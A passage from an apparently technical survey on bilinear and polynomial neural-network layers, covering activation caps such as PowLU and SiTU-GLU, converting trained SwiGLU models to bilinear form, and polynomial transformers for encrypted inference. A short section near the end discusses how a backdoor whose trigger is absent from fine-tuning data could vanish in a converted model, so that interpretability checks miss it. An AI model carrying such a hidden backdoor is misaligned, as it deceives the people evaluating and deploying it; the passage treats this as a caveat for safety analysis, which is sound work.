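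The training loss can look normal long before that. In StepFun's test without any clipping, the largest expert output in layer 45 grew explosively while layer 38 stayed stable, yet the median expert output was steady and the loss curve looked the same as in the runs with clipping. StepFun therefore recommends logging the size of every expert's output and watching the ratio of the largest to the median in each layer. Averaging over experts would hide the problem, because one or two experts out of 288 hardly change the average.

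Loss spikes can also come from outside the MLP. StepFun had earlier seen sharp spikes that often disappeared when training resumed from a nearby checkpoint. Rounding error in one of Muon's calculations caused them, and they stopped when StepFun changed the number format for that calculation. By contrast, an activation blow-up builds over many steps and shows in the ratio first.

### Caps in production models

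StepFun tried two remedies. The first was to clip the weights. If the largest output of an expert's matrix W, measured as the length of Wx over a set of inputs, exceeded a limit τ, StepFun multiplied W by τ divided by that length. This only delayed the blow-up, as one would expect if the factors have normal lengths and only their product is extreme. The second was to clip the hidden activations before the down matrix:

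h → min(max(h, −c), c)

Limiting the activations kept the largest expert outputs under control in every layer that StepFun plotted. It had almost no side effects, because normal activations rarely reach the limit.

OpenAI's gpt-oss limits the two factors instead. *PowLU* calls this method SwiGLU-Clip and describes it as a cap on the gate and a clamp on the linear factor, which corresponds roughly to

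swish(min(z, c₁)) · min(max(u, −c₂), c₂)

The gate needs a limit only on the positive side, since swish already goes to zero on the negative side. Ant Group objects that a hard limit may discard useful information. Beyond the limit, the output no longer depends on how large z is, and the gradient for z is zero.

PowLU, Ant Group's own replacement, slows the growth gradually. Its hidden entry is f(z)·u, where f(z) is swish(z) for z ≤ 0 and

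f(z) = z^(m/(√z + 1)) · sigmoid(z) for z > 0

with m = 3. The exponent is 3 near zero, 1 at z = 4, and approaches zero as z grows. Ant Group proves that z·f(z), the output when z = u, always increases with positive z. The gate f alone doesn't. It peaks at about 5.3 when z is near 13 and then falls slowly towards 1, so at very large z the hidden entry is close to u.

Kimi K3's SiTU-GLU uses a smooth cap on each factor. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, write it with the function c_b(t) = b·tanh(t/b), which is close to t when t is small and levels off at b or −b:

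c₄(z) · sigmoid(z) · c₂₅(u)

No hidden entry can exceed 4 × 25 = 100 in absolute value. Moonshot AI adopted this function to stop activations from growing through the long chain of matrix multiplications in its very sparse mixture of experts.

The table compares the four layers when z and u are equal.

| z = u | Bilinear | SwiGLU | PowLU | SiTU-GLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
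| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 37 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 351 | 100 |

At an input of 1, the three gated layers give almost the same output. At an input of 100, the outputs of PowLU and SiTU-GLU fit within FP8's maximum of 448 without a scale factor, while the other two exceed it more than twentyfold. PowLU's output still has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to u.

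### What the caps cost

Ant Group compared PowLU with SwiGLU in mixture-of-experts models of several sizes. The nearly overlapping scaling curves described earlier cover 26 to 368 million active parameters. In a separate test of models with 47 million active parameters trained on 29.8 billion tokens, SwiGLU had a loss of 1.910, and PowLU had 1.913, 1.912 and 1.914 for m = 2, 3 and 4. The choice of m matters little, and PowLU may be very slightly worse at this size.

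| Total parameters | Training tokens | SwiGLU, mean score | SwiGLU-Clip, mean score | PowLU, mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9B | 600B | 40.4 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| 124B | 800B | 61.0 | not tested | 61.9 |

The means are simple averages of the 17 benchmark scores that Ant Group reports for each model. PowLU had the highest score on 13 benchmarks at 7.9 billion parameters and on 12 at 124 billion. One benchmark, ARC-challenge, accounts for about two fifths of the difference between the means at the larger size. The results show no sign that PowLU does harm at these sizes, but an advantage of about one point, with only one run of each model, is weak evidence that it improves the model.

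In the FP8 comparison, SwiGLU-Clip delayed the loss spikes but still had one around step 77,000, while PowLU's loss stayed smooth at about 1.32. However, Ant Group produced both models by taking one trained with SwiGLU and replacing its activation partway through training. The replacement disturbs the model, and the loss has to recover, so the curves mix the effect of the new activation with the effect of switching. Loss spikes also depend partly on chance, and the comparison has only one run per activation. It shows that PowLU can stabilise a particular run. Showing that PowLU prevents spikes would require training several FP8 models with each activation from the first step.

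SiTU-GLU has much less public evidence. Moonshot AI credits stable training at 2.8 trillion parameters to SiTU-GLU, a new routing method, a modified optimiser and gated attention together, so the claim doesn't show how much SiTU-GLU contributed. Su and colleagues trained one matched pair of 393-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with the same random seed.

| Measure | SwiGLU | SiTU-GLU |
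|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 16.71 | 16.95 |
| Mean of three synthetic retrieval tests | 75.5% | 60.7% |
| Mean of seven other tests | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| Largest activation on the first token | 261 | 241 |

The perplexities correspond to a loss about 0.015 higher for SiTU-GLU. Almost all of the drop in benchmark scores comes from the retrieval tests, where the model must find a value hidden in a long text. Scores on these tests vary a lot between the small models in the same paper. On the hardest one, a 340-million-parameter model scored 26% and a 1.3-billion-parameter model of the same design scored 3%, so one pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether SiTU-GLU damages retrieval.

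The last row is more informative. The cap lowered the largest activation, measured in the residual stream, by only 8%. Limiting each hidden entry to 100 does not limit the MLP's output, because the down matrix can multiply entries by large weights and add many of them. This small model also had little need for the cap, and a model at risk of overflow could benefit more.

### Whether an MLP needs large outputs

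Capping would be risky if good performance depended on large gate values. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests this with MemGLU, whose gate is

φ(z) = c₀·tanh(z)/cosh(z)

It peaks at z = 0.88 with a value of c₀/2 and falls back to zero as z grows. The constant c₀ makes the typical gate output at the start of training equal to SwiGLU's. With three random seeds at each size, MemGLU's loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. At each size, the difference was in the same direction for every seed, so the reversal might be a real effect of scale. If so, MemGLU could fall further behind in larger models, and these two sizes are far too small to rule that out.

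Trained SwiGLU models do depend on large positive gate values. Changing the gate for all z above 0.88, without further training, raised their loss.

| Change to the gate above z = 0.88 | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it at its value at 0.88 | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Make it decay smoothly | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Set it to zero | +0.40 | +0.96 |

In the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models, only 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but they produced 55% of the hidden vectors' total squared size. In MemGLU models of that size, 4% were above 0.88, and they produced 9%. The two kinds of model use their gates differently but reach nearly the same loss. A team training a small model can therefore choose a closed gate from the start with little effect on loss, but adding one afterwards does a lot of damage. Production caps are much looser than a limit at 0.88, so changing a cap late should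 do less damage.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some outliers are useful. One very large entry makes all the others smaller during normalisation, so a model can use it to control their scale. The model's learned weights then almost erase the large entry itself after normalisation. In one model, the weight on the outlier entry was as low as 0.004, while most weights were close to 1.

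If this is right, an MLP that produces smaller outliers should do worse unless the model has another way to control the scale. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. They compared SwiGLU with the plain GLU, whose entry sigmoid(z)·u grows in proportion to u rather than quadratically.

| Added to the model | SwiGLU, largest activation | GLU, largest activation | SwiGLU, loss | GLU, loss |
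|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 1,300 | 1.964 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 800 | 1.957 | 1.955 |
| Gated attention, learned scale before normalisation | 640 | 150 | 1.954 | 1.952 |
| Gated attention, gate after normalisation | 430 | 280 | 1.951 | 1.948 |

Without additions, GLU has smaller outliers than SwiGLU and a loss 0.011 higher. This gap in loss disappears once the attention output has its own sigmoid gate. GLU's lead of 0.002 or 0.003 in the last three rows could be chance. But the disappearance of the gap suggests that part of SwiGLU's advantage comes from producing outliers that the rest of the model needs, and that a model with explicit gates needs them less.

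Clipping the residual stream worked much less well. In the model without gated attention, limits of 10 and 100 made training diverge, and a limit of 1,000 caused frequent spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, the model trained even with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. StepFun's clipping did no visible harm, probably because it acts inside the experts and affects only the rare extreme entries. A cap is therefore safest when it applies to the MLP's hidden entries and the model has some other way to rescale its activations.

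This result is encouraging but indirect evidence for bilinear layers. GLU still has a sigmoid, and its outliers are smaller because it grows more slowly than SwiGLU. A bilinear layer grows at least as fast as SwiGLU, so explicit gating would have to reduce the model's need for outliers without help from the MLP.

### What caps do to weight-based analysis

Caps remove the region of large positive z, where a SwiGLU entry is almost exactly zu. At z = u = 10, SwiGLU is within 0.01% of the bilinear product zu, while SiTU-GLU is 37% of it. Caps may affect few entries, but the MemGLU experiment shows that a few large entries can produce most of a layer's output.

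Of the three kinds of cap, hard clipping complicates the analysis least, because it changes nothing until an entry reaches a limit. In gpt-oss's version, an entry is proportional to u when only the gate is at its limit, and constant when both factors are. Both cases are simpler than the original formula, but the analyst has to know which entries are at their limits.

SiTU-GLU keeps a version of the identity for x and −x. Since c_b(−t) = −c_b(t) and sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1, adding the layer's outputs at x and −x gives

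MLP(x) + MLP(−x) = D(c₄(Gx) ⊙ c₂₅(Ux))

This is the bilinear counterpart with both projections capped. It is close to D(Gx ⊙ Ux) when the entries are small, so the interaction matrices from Kimi K3's weights still approximately describe part of the layer. The cap on z lowers the product by 2% at z = 1, 24% at z = 4 and 61% at z = 10. The cap on u has little effect until u is well above 10. To judge whether K3's interaction matrices are useful, an analyst would need to measure how often z exceeds about 4 on real text and how much of the output comes from those entries.

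PowLU is further from bilinear even for small inputs, so an analyst can't treat a PowLU layer as a SwiGLU layer with a modified tail. The identity holds only if f(z) − f(−z) = z, which for PowLU is true only at z = 0, 1 and 4. The difference is 0.05 at z = 0.1 and 5.3 at z = 10, about half the required value in each case. The gate also has a kink at zero, where its slope changes from ½ on the left to 0 on the right.

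MemGLU's gate, like SQS-GLU's, changes sign with z. Near zero the gate is close to c₀z, so the layer is approximately bilinear, but at the peak at z = 0.88 the gate is 43% below c₀z.

### Controlling a bilinear layer without a cap

A bilinear layer has more ways to produce outliers than SwiGLU. When z = u = −10, the SwiGLU entry is almost zero and the bilinear entry is 100. If inputs are equally likely to have either sign, a bilinear layer has roughly twice as many very large entries. The growth described earlier is also as fast in a bilinear layer when z and u both start negative as when both start positive, whereas in SwiGLU a negative gate input weakens the gradients for both rows and the growth stalls.

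Quadratic growth alone doesn't prevent large-scale training. Nemotron 3 and Amazon Ergo both use squared ReLU, which also grows quadratically and whose two factors are always aligned. But squared ReLU can set entries to zero, and these models' training recipes may include other safeguards.

Several remedies leave the trained layer exactly bilinear:

| Remedy | Largest test described here | Tested on a bilinear layer? |
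|---|---|---|
| Normalised inputs | Standard in large models | Yes, in Shazeer's T5-base models |
| Weight decay | Standard in large models | Yes, in small image classifiers, but not as a test of stability |
| Weight clipping | *Step 3.5 Flash* | No, only on SwiGLU |
| Learned scale before normalisation | 24.6B-parameter model | No, only on SwiGLU and GLU |
| BF16 instead of FP8 | Ant Group's large SwiGLU model | No |

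Normalising the input gives a firm limit. It fixes the squared length of x at about d, the number of entries, so the eigenvalues of a single hidden entry give its largest possible value:

½(g·w + |g||w|)·d

The limit is ½|g||w|d when the rows are perpendicular and |g||w|d when they are parallel, so alignment at most doubles it. Like the earlier bound on omitted eigenvectors, this limit is very loose. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it is thousands of times the typical value on random inputs. Normalisation prevents unlimited growth for fixed weights, but training can still turn the rows towards a common input.

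Limiting the lengths of g and w can't reduce the ratio of extreme to typical values, because it lowers both in the same proportion, as a scale factor in the number format would. The ratio depends on how closely the rows point towards inputs that actually occur. This agrees with StepFun's finding that weight clipping only delayed the blow-up. Weight limits can still keep one layer from dominating the residual stream, provided that they include the down matrix.

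Training can also penalise large activations directly, for example by adding β times the average of h⁴ to the loss, where h is a hidden entry. The fourth power penalises rare large entries heavily and ordinary ones very little. The penalty is used only in training, so the finished layer is exactly bilinear. Clipping runaway experts made no visible difference to StepFun's loss curves, which suggests that suppressing them would do little harm. The results of Qiu and colleagues suggest applying the penalty to hidden entries rather than to the residual stream, where outliers may be useful. A penalty does not guarantee that activations will stay small on inputs unlike the training data, and none of the experiments described here used one on a bilinear language model.

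Explicit gating is harder to reconcile with a polynomial network. Removing the final sigmoid from Qiu and colleagues' gate after normalisation led to unstable outliers when the gate had a separate value for each entry, and to divergence when it had a single value for the whole vector. Their learned scale before normalisation is more promising, because it only multiplies each entry by a constant. It cut the largest activation in the gated-attention model from 2,800 to 640 and slightly lowered the loss, but it moves the large values into the normalisation step rather than removing them. Reducing weights and activations to four bits in their 24.6-billion-parameter model lowered average benchmark scores by 2.8 points with the learned scale, 1.5 without it and 1.2 with the sigmoid gate.

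The simplest precaution is to store the hidden entries in BF16 and use FP8 elsewhere. This removes the risk of overflow in those entries without changing the function the MLP computes, but it is slower and uses more memory. It wouldn't stop an expert from dominating the final prediction.

A team could also train a bilinear layer with a hard clip as a safety limit and record how often any entry reaches it. When no entry reaches the limit, the layer is exactly bilinear and the interaction matrices apply in full. If entries almost never reach it, removing the clip after training would change almost nothing on ordinary text. The rare clipped inputs would need separate study, and they could include inputs chosen to make the model misbehave.

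## Removing the gate from a model that is already trained

A team with a trained SwiGLU model can make it bilinear by removing the gate function φ during a short period of further training, instead of training a bilinear model from scratch. This keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining. Deleting φ from a trained layer without adjusting the other weights does heavy damage, so the question is how much training those weights need to compensate.

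### Lowering β

Swish has a version with an adjustable parameter β:

swish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz)

The swish gate, z · sigmoid(βz), is the gate in deployed SwiGLU models when β = 1. At β = 0, the sigmoid equals ½ for every input, so the gate is z/2 and the layer is ½D(Gx ⊙ Ux). This is an ordinary bilinear layer once the ½ is folded into D. Pearce and colleagues convert a model by gradually lowering β to 0 during fine-tuning, then training the bilinear model further. A GeGLU model such as Gemma could start from β = 1.7, where swish closely follows GELU.

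The identity for x and −x holds at every β, because sigmoid(βz) and sigmoid(−βz) sum to 1. If the weights stay fixed, lowering β therefore leaves the layer's bilinear half unchanged and shrinks the remainder R, whose hidden entries each become ½z·tanh(βz/2)·u. The table shows the gate's output as β falls. The last row gives the bilinear share of a hidden entry's variance when z and u are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1.

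| z | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.48 | −1.08 | −2.00 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.52 | 2.92 | 2.00 |
| Bilinear share | 70% | 87% | 96% | 100% |

The hardest change is at large negative z, where a closed gate opens. A hidden entry that contributed almost nothing at z = −4 then contributes −2u, and other weights have to cancel it. Nearly half of this change happens in the last quarter of a linear schedule, between β = 0.25 and β = 0, so a schedule that slows towards the end might work better.

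The converted layer could also have a better starting point than ½zu. With a bias on the gate, it could start from the best quadratic approximation for Gaussian inputs and still be exactly quadratic.

Other deployed gates have to be removed differently. For squared ReLU, one can replace max(0, z)² with z·max(az, z) and raise a from 0 to 1, which ends at z². For Kimi K3's SiTU-GLU, one would lower β in the sigmoid and gradually raise both caps until they have no effect. These methods follow from the formulas, but the published test of lowering β used an ordinary SwiGLU model.

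### The TinyLlama test

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, an open-weight model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, pretrained for 3 trillion tokens. They used a single A40 GPU. They lowered β linearly to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text from FineWeb, then trained the bilinear model on another 280 million. As a control, they trained the original model on the same amount of text without changing β. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking.

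The 400 million tokens are about 0.013% of the pretraining data, so the conversion took very little compute. But the loss gap of 0.05 is about four times the final gap between bilinear and SwiGLU in Shazeer's models, which trained with their own MLP type from the start. On the scaling curve that Loshchilov and Ginsburg used, a gap of 0.05 at a loss of about 2.3 would correspond to roughly 50% more pretraining compute. That curve comes from a different kind of model, so the 50% figure only indicates that the gap is not small. Longer training would probably reduce the gap, but there is no reason to expect a converted model to do better than one that was bilinear throughout.

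The earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, reports a similar experiment in more detail.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105M | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105M | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500M | 2.354 |

TinyLlama's pretraining data had a different mix of text from FineWeb, so any further training on FineWeb lowers the loss on it. Without the fine-tuned original in the second row, the conversion would therefore appear to lower the loss by 0.2. After 105 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the fine-tuned original's. After 500 million, it was 0.060 higher than that of a control that had stopped improving at 105 million.

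The workshop paper also compares lowering β gradually with setting it to 0 at the start. Both runs reached the same loss after 105 million tokens, so this experiment gives no evidence that the gradual schedule is necessary. The weights may just need time to adapt to the missing gate, whether it is removed gradually or at once. The gradual schedule may still help in a larger model or at a higher learning rate than the very low one used here (3 × 10⁻⁶).

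Neither paper reports how the converted TinyLlama performs on downstream tasks. Pearce and colleagues also did not convert a larger model, a mixture of experts, or a model that had been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The lack of results for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning matters to anyone who wants to analyse a deployed assistant, because fine-tuning on web text could weaken the assistant's refusals or its ability to follow instructions while barely changing its loss on web text.

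The tests also do not show whether the converted model computes in the same way as the original. Trained SwiGLU models get much of their output from a few large gate values, so if the conversion changes those values, the model may have to produce the same results in a different way.

### Training the converted model to imitate the original

Pearce and colleagues trained the converted model on ordinary next-token prediction, which doesn't reward agreement with the original model. Distillation trains the bilinear model, called the student, to match the probabilities that the original model, called the teacher, gives to every token in the vocabulary. For TinyLlama, this provides 32,000 target values at each position in the text instead of one correct token. A team can combine distillation with β-lowering by keeping a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher.

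A stricter version trains each bilinear layer separately to reproduce the output of the SwiGLU layer it replaces. This keeps the two models aligned layer by layer, so findings are easier to transfer between them. But a bilinear layer computes a quadratic function of its input however many hidden entries it has, so widening it can't improve on the best quadratic fit. For a single hidden entry with Gaussian inputs, that fit explains 82% of the variance, and Belrose and Rigg's formulas give it without training.

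Training the whole student together avoids this limit, because later layers can correct the errors of earlier ones. But computation may then move between layers, so the student's layer 10 might no longer do what the teacher's layer 10 did. Replacing each original layer with two bilinear layers would allow a closer match, but each pair would be a polynomial of degree 4 instead of 2. We don't know how much distillation would narrow TinyLlama's gap.

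### Polynomial transformers for encrypted inference

Cryptographers have gone much further in turning transformers into polynomials, so that a server can run a model on a user's data without decrypting it. CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme usually used for this, supports only addition and multiplication, so the activation functions, softmax and normalisation must all become polynomials or sequences of polynomial steps.

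In *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023) built the first fully polynomial transformer. They replaced softmax with a simpler function, trained the model from scratch, and trained it further with a penalty on the largest inputs to each remaining non-polynomial function. Finally, they replaced those functions with polynomials fitted to the reduced input ranges.

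The table gives the perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after each stage.

| Stage | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| New attention | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After range penalty | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| Fully polynomial | 19.89 | 18.91 |

The total drop in performance is equivalent to a loss increase of 0.05 with 6 layers and 0.11 with 12. More than 80% of it comes from the last step, which inserts the fitted polynomials with no training afterwards. The small errors in each layer seem to build up with depth. In image classifiers, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on one dataset and from 59.4% to 58.9% on another.

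The range penalty, which cut the largest activation inputs in one model from about 70 to 20, is closely related to lowering β. For a SwiGLU layer, swish_β(z) equals swish(βz)/β, so lowering β is the same as multiplying G by β and dividing D by β. Penalising large gate inputs therefore pushes the layer towards its bilinear half, but never removes the remainder completely.

In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) scaled this approach to 1.4 billion parameters. They started from the pretrained weights of Pythia, a family of open-weight models, changed the attention function and continued training. They then applied a range penalty and substituted polynomials. On eight tasks without examples in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.9%. With five examples, it rose from 53.7% to 54.3%.

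The second average includes a serious loss on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.7%, but a rise from 36.5% to 54.8% on WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, more than made up for it. The comparison also lacks a matched control, because the original models' scores come from the Pythia paper. The 70-million-parameter polynomial model beat its original by almost three points on average when given no examples, which suggests that the extra training helped and may hide part of the loss from the conversion. The polynomial version of RoBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions, lost about one percentage point on three language-understanding tasks.

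The more recent *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits polynomials to a finished model, Llama-2-7B, without retraining it. The main difficulty was outliers, because a polynomial needs a higher degree to be accurate over a wider range. The paper adds fixed tokens before the user's text to absorb some of the extreme activations that would otherwise appear later. It also rotates the activation vectors and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate. A suitable rotation turns (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which has the same length but no outlier. Rotating g and x together leaves the gate input z = g·x unchanged, so rotations help with numerical precision but don't narrow the range over which swish needs an approximation.

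Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, used similar methods on Llama-3-8B. To decide how accurate each polynomial had to be, they added random errors to the original functions and measured the perplexity. The model tolerated errors of up to 0.02 in every swish output. Replacing swish with z/2 causes an error of 1.93 at z = 4, almost a hundred times larger. This helps explain why a bilinear conversion needs retraining and a close polynomial fit doesn't.

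The polynomial approximations raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, a loss increase of 0.01, measured on only 1,016 tokens. Fitting swish about eighty times more accurately, and several other functions more closely, gave no improvement, so the remaining error probably has little to do with the gate.

The low loss depends on polynomials of high degree. Fan and colleagues' swish polynomials have an average degree of 23, down from 64 with the stricter error limit. Multiplying by u makes each MLP a polynomial of degree 24. Over 32 layers, the MLPs alone would give a polynomial of degree about 10⁴⁴, compared with about 4 × 10⁹ for bilinear layers. Even a single layer would have terms that multiply up to 24 inputs together, which no interaction matrix can describe.

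| Conversion | Parts made polynomial | Further training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, 1.1B | MLP gates only | 400M tokens | Loss +0.05 |
| Zimerman and colleagues, 96M | All | Trained from scratch | Loss +0.11 |
| *PowerSoftmax*, 1.4B | All | Continued pretraining | Accuracy −1.0 points without examples |
| Fan and colleagues, 8B | All | None | Loss +0.01 |

In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) survey 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters under this kind of encryption. Only 20% of the systems keep the whole prompt encrypted and leave the standard model unmodified. The survey finds that polynomial approximations of unmodified models keep high task accuracy up to Llama-3-8B, but encrypted inference is about ten thousand times slower than ordinary inference. Encryption causes most of the slowdown, which would not affect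 someone who only wanted to analyse the polynomial. For analysis, the useful result is that a deployed transformer can still work well on ordinary inputs after polynomials replace all its non-polynomial operations. This does not show that the resulting polynomial is easier to understand than the original functions.

These polynomials are also accurate only within the range they were fitted to. Fan and colleagues measured the largest and smallest inputs on sample text and widened the range by a factor of 1.2. Typical input sizes were about the same on two text collections, though they differed in some layers, and the margin doesn't guarantee that every input will fall inside the range. A degree-23 polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval centred on zero can exceed 800,000 at a point 20% beyond the edge, whereas a bilinear entry grows by 44% when its input grows by 20%.

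### Judging a conversion

These experiments suggest five checks for anyone assessing a claim that a deployed model has become polynomial.

| Check | What to compare | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and range | The degree of each layer, and the inputs for which the formula holds | Treating a degree-24 approximation as if it were bilinear |
| Matched control | The original model after the same further training | Crediting the conversion with the benefit of new data |
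| Loss and task scores | Every task separately, over several runs | Missing a large drop behind a stable average |
| Agreement | Both models' probabilities on each token, including rare inputs | Assuming that equal loss means equal behaviour |
| Activation ranges | The largest z, u and hidden entries in both models | Missing overflow or inputs outside a fitted range |

Agreement between the converted model and the original needs the most care. An average loss gap of 0.05 could mean that the converted model is slightly worse on every token, or that the gap is 5 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. On those tokens, the converted model would give the correct token about 150 times less probability than the original. An evaluator should therefore check the largest disagreements as well as the mean, and include inputs that are rare in the fine-tuning data, such as requests the original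 refuses, less common languages and very long documents.

The range check matters even for a bilinear conversion, whose formula holds for every input, because hidden entries that a closed gate used to suppress can overflow a low-precision format.

### Whether findings carry back to the original

An obvious objection to this approach is that researchers who analyse a bilinear version of a deployed SwiGLU assistant are learning about a network that nobody uses. *Weight-based Decomposition* concedes much of this, warning that fine-tuning may change the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably.

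The objection is strongest when the researchers find nothing. Suppose the original model contains a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the fine-tuning text. Next-token training on that text does nothing to preserve the backdoor, and changing the gates may destroy it. Finding no backdoor in the converted model would then be no evidence that the original lacks one. Distillation has the same weakness unless the trigger is in the data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' similarity score can't be used to compare the two models, because it requires both to be polynomial and the original isn't.

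Positive findings are more useful, because researchers can treat them as hypotheses and test them on the original model. If an eigenvector in the converted model seems to detect negation, they can run the original layer on that eigenvector and its negative, or remove the direction from the original's activations and see whether its predictions change in the same way.

Another check is to compare interaction matrices before and after conversion. For any output direction, fine-tuning starts from the interaction matrix of the original layer's bilinear half. If the matrix is nearly the same after conversion, researchers could have calculated it from the original weights without converting the model, and whatever the original did through R has disappeared or moved elsewhere. If the matrix has changed a lot, the new part may reproduce what R did, or it may be something the original never computed.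 Researchers would have to run both models to find out which.

*Weight-based Decomposition* responds by proposing to use the bilinear model as well as study it. If developers deploy the converted model, it only has to work well enough, even if it works differently from the original. This is the more convincing case for conversion, but the developers would have to repeat the original's capability and safety evaluations on the converted model, because results for the SwiGLU model would not cover it.

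For that purpose, it probably makes sense to convert the base model first and do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning afterwards. The later training could then repair some of the damage, and the web text used in the conversion would not overwrite the assistant's behaviour. Developers would also learn whether a bilinear model stays stable under reinforcement learning, which the TinyLlama test didn't cover. They could run a much longer conversion than in that test. One percent of TinyLlama's pretraining tokens would be 30 billion, 75 times as many as Pearce and colleagues used.

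## Replacing softmax attention with a polynomial

Even if all of a model's MLPs are bilinear, softmax keeps its attention layers from being polynomials. The interaction matrices describe each MLP in terms of its own input. That input has usually passed through attention layers, so an analyst can't trace it back to the tokens just by multiplying weights.

### What softmax does to the scores

An attention head multiplies the vector xᵢ at each position by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score between the current position i and an earlier position j is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, usually divided by a constant. Leaving that constant out, the head's output is

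oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

where both sums run over all positions up to i. The scores and values are polynomials in the x vectors, but the exponential and the division are not.

Softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens, so the weight on each token depends on every other token. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token with a score of 3 cuts the first token's weight to 0.26, although the first token and the query haven't changed. An analyst therefore can't work out what one token contributes to another from those two tokens alone.

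### Bilinear attention

Bilinear attention gives each head a second set of query and key matrices and multiplies the two scores:

oᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)vⱼ

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues count this as a polynomial of degree 5. The two queries contribute two factors of xᵢ, and the two keys and the value contribute three factors of xⱼ. The causal mask, which hides later positions, doesn't change the degree because it only multiplies weights by 0 or 1. Rotary position embeddings don't change it either, because they rotate queries and keys by angles that depend only on position. The tied version, which uses the same queries and keys twice to give the weight (qᵢ·kⱼ)², also has degree 5.

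Each token's contribution now depends only on the two vectors involved and their positions, so adding a third token doesn't change it. The two scores work like the two factors in a bilinear MLP's hidden entry, since both must be large for the token to get a large weight. An untied head can subtract a token's value by giving it a negative weight. A tied head's weights are never negative, and it gives a score of −3 the same weight as a score of 3.

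Without the division, the weights no longer have to sum to one, so a bilinear head can output almost nothing when no token matches. A softmax head can't do this through its weights alone. But nothing limits the size of the bilinear head's output. Doubling every x multiplies the output by 32, and in the tied version the total weight tends to grow with the length of the text. Dividing by the position number i would counter this growth and keep the layer polynomial, because i doesn't depend on what the text contains.

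### Reordering the sums

Computing a weight for every pair of tokens takes work proportional to the square of the text length n. A polynomial head can avoid this by using the identity

(q·k)(q′·k′) = (q⊗q′)·(k⊗k′)

where q⊗q′ lists the products of every entry of q with every entry of q′. For example, let q = (1, 2), q′ = (3, 1), k = (2, 1) and k′ = (1, 4). The two scores are 4 and 7, and their product is 28. The two lists are (3, 1, 6, 2) and (2, 8, 1, 4), whose dot product is 6 + 8 + 6 + 8 = 28.

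The head's output can then be rewritten as

oᵢ = (Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ⊗k′ⱼ)ᵀ)(qᵢ⊗q′ᵢ)

The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the model can keep it as a running total and add one term for each new token. If queries, keys and values all have dₕ entries (the head dimension), the total consists of dₕ³ numbers. Each update and each read takes about dₕ³ multiplications. Processing n tokens therefore takes about 2ndₕ³ multiplications, compared with about 2n²dₕ for softmax attention, and these counts are equal when n = dₕ².

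For a head dimension of 128, the crossover is at 16,384 tokens. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* derives the same formula, but its worked example mistakenly gives 1,600, about a tenth of the correct value. With a million tokens, bilinear attention needs about 61 times less arithmetic than softmax attention. A good softmax implementation skips the half of the token pairs that the causal mask hides, which would double the crossover and halve that factor.

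The polynomial starts to save memory at a shorter text length. Mongaras and Larson (2026), in *2Mamba2Furious*, use the tied version, where about half the products in the list are duplicates. They calculate that, with a head dimension of 64, the running total takes less memory than softmax's store of past keys and values once the text exceeds about 1,058 tokens.

Actual speed gains are smaller than operation counts alone would imply. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (Gelada, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exponential with a power of the score, a method called power attention. At 65,536 tokens with a head dimension of 64, the squared version ran 3.3 times as fast as Flash Attention, a highly optimised softmax program, compared with 16 times by operation count. With a head dimension of 32, it ran 8.6 times as fast, compared with 64 times by operation count. Higher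 powers soon become impractical, because with a head dimension of 64 the list of distinct products has 2,080 entries for the square and 766,480 for the fourth power.

### Limited rank and denser patterns

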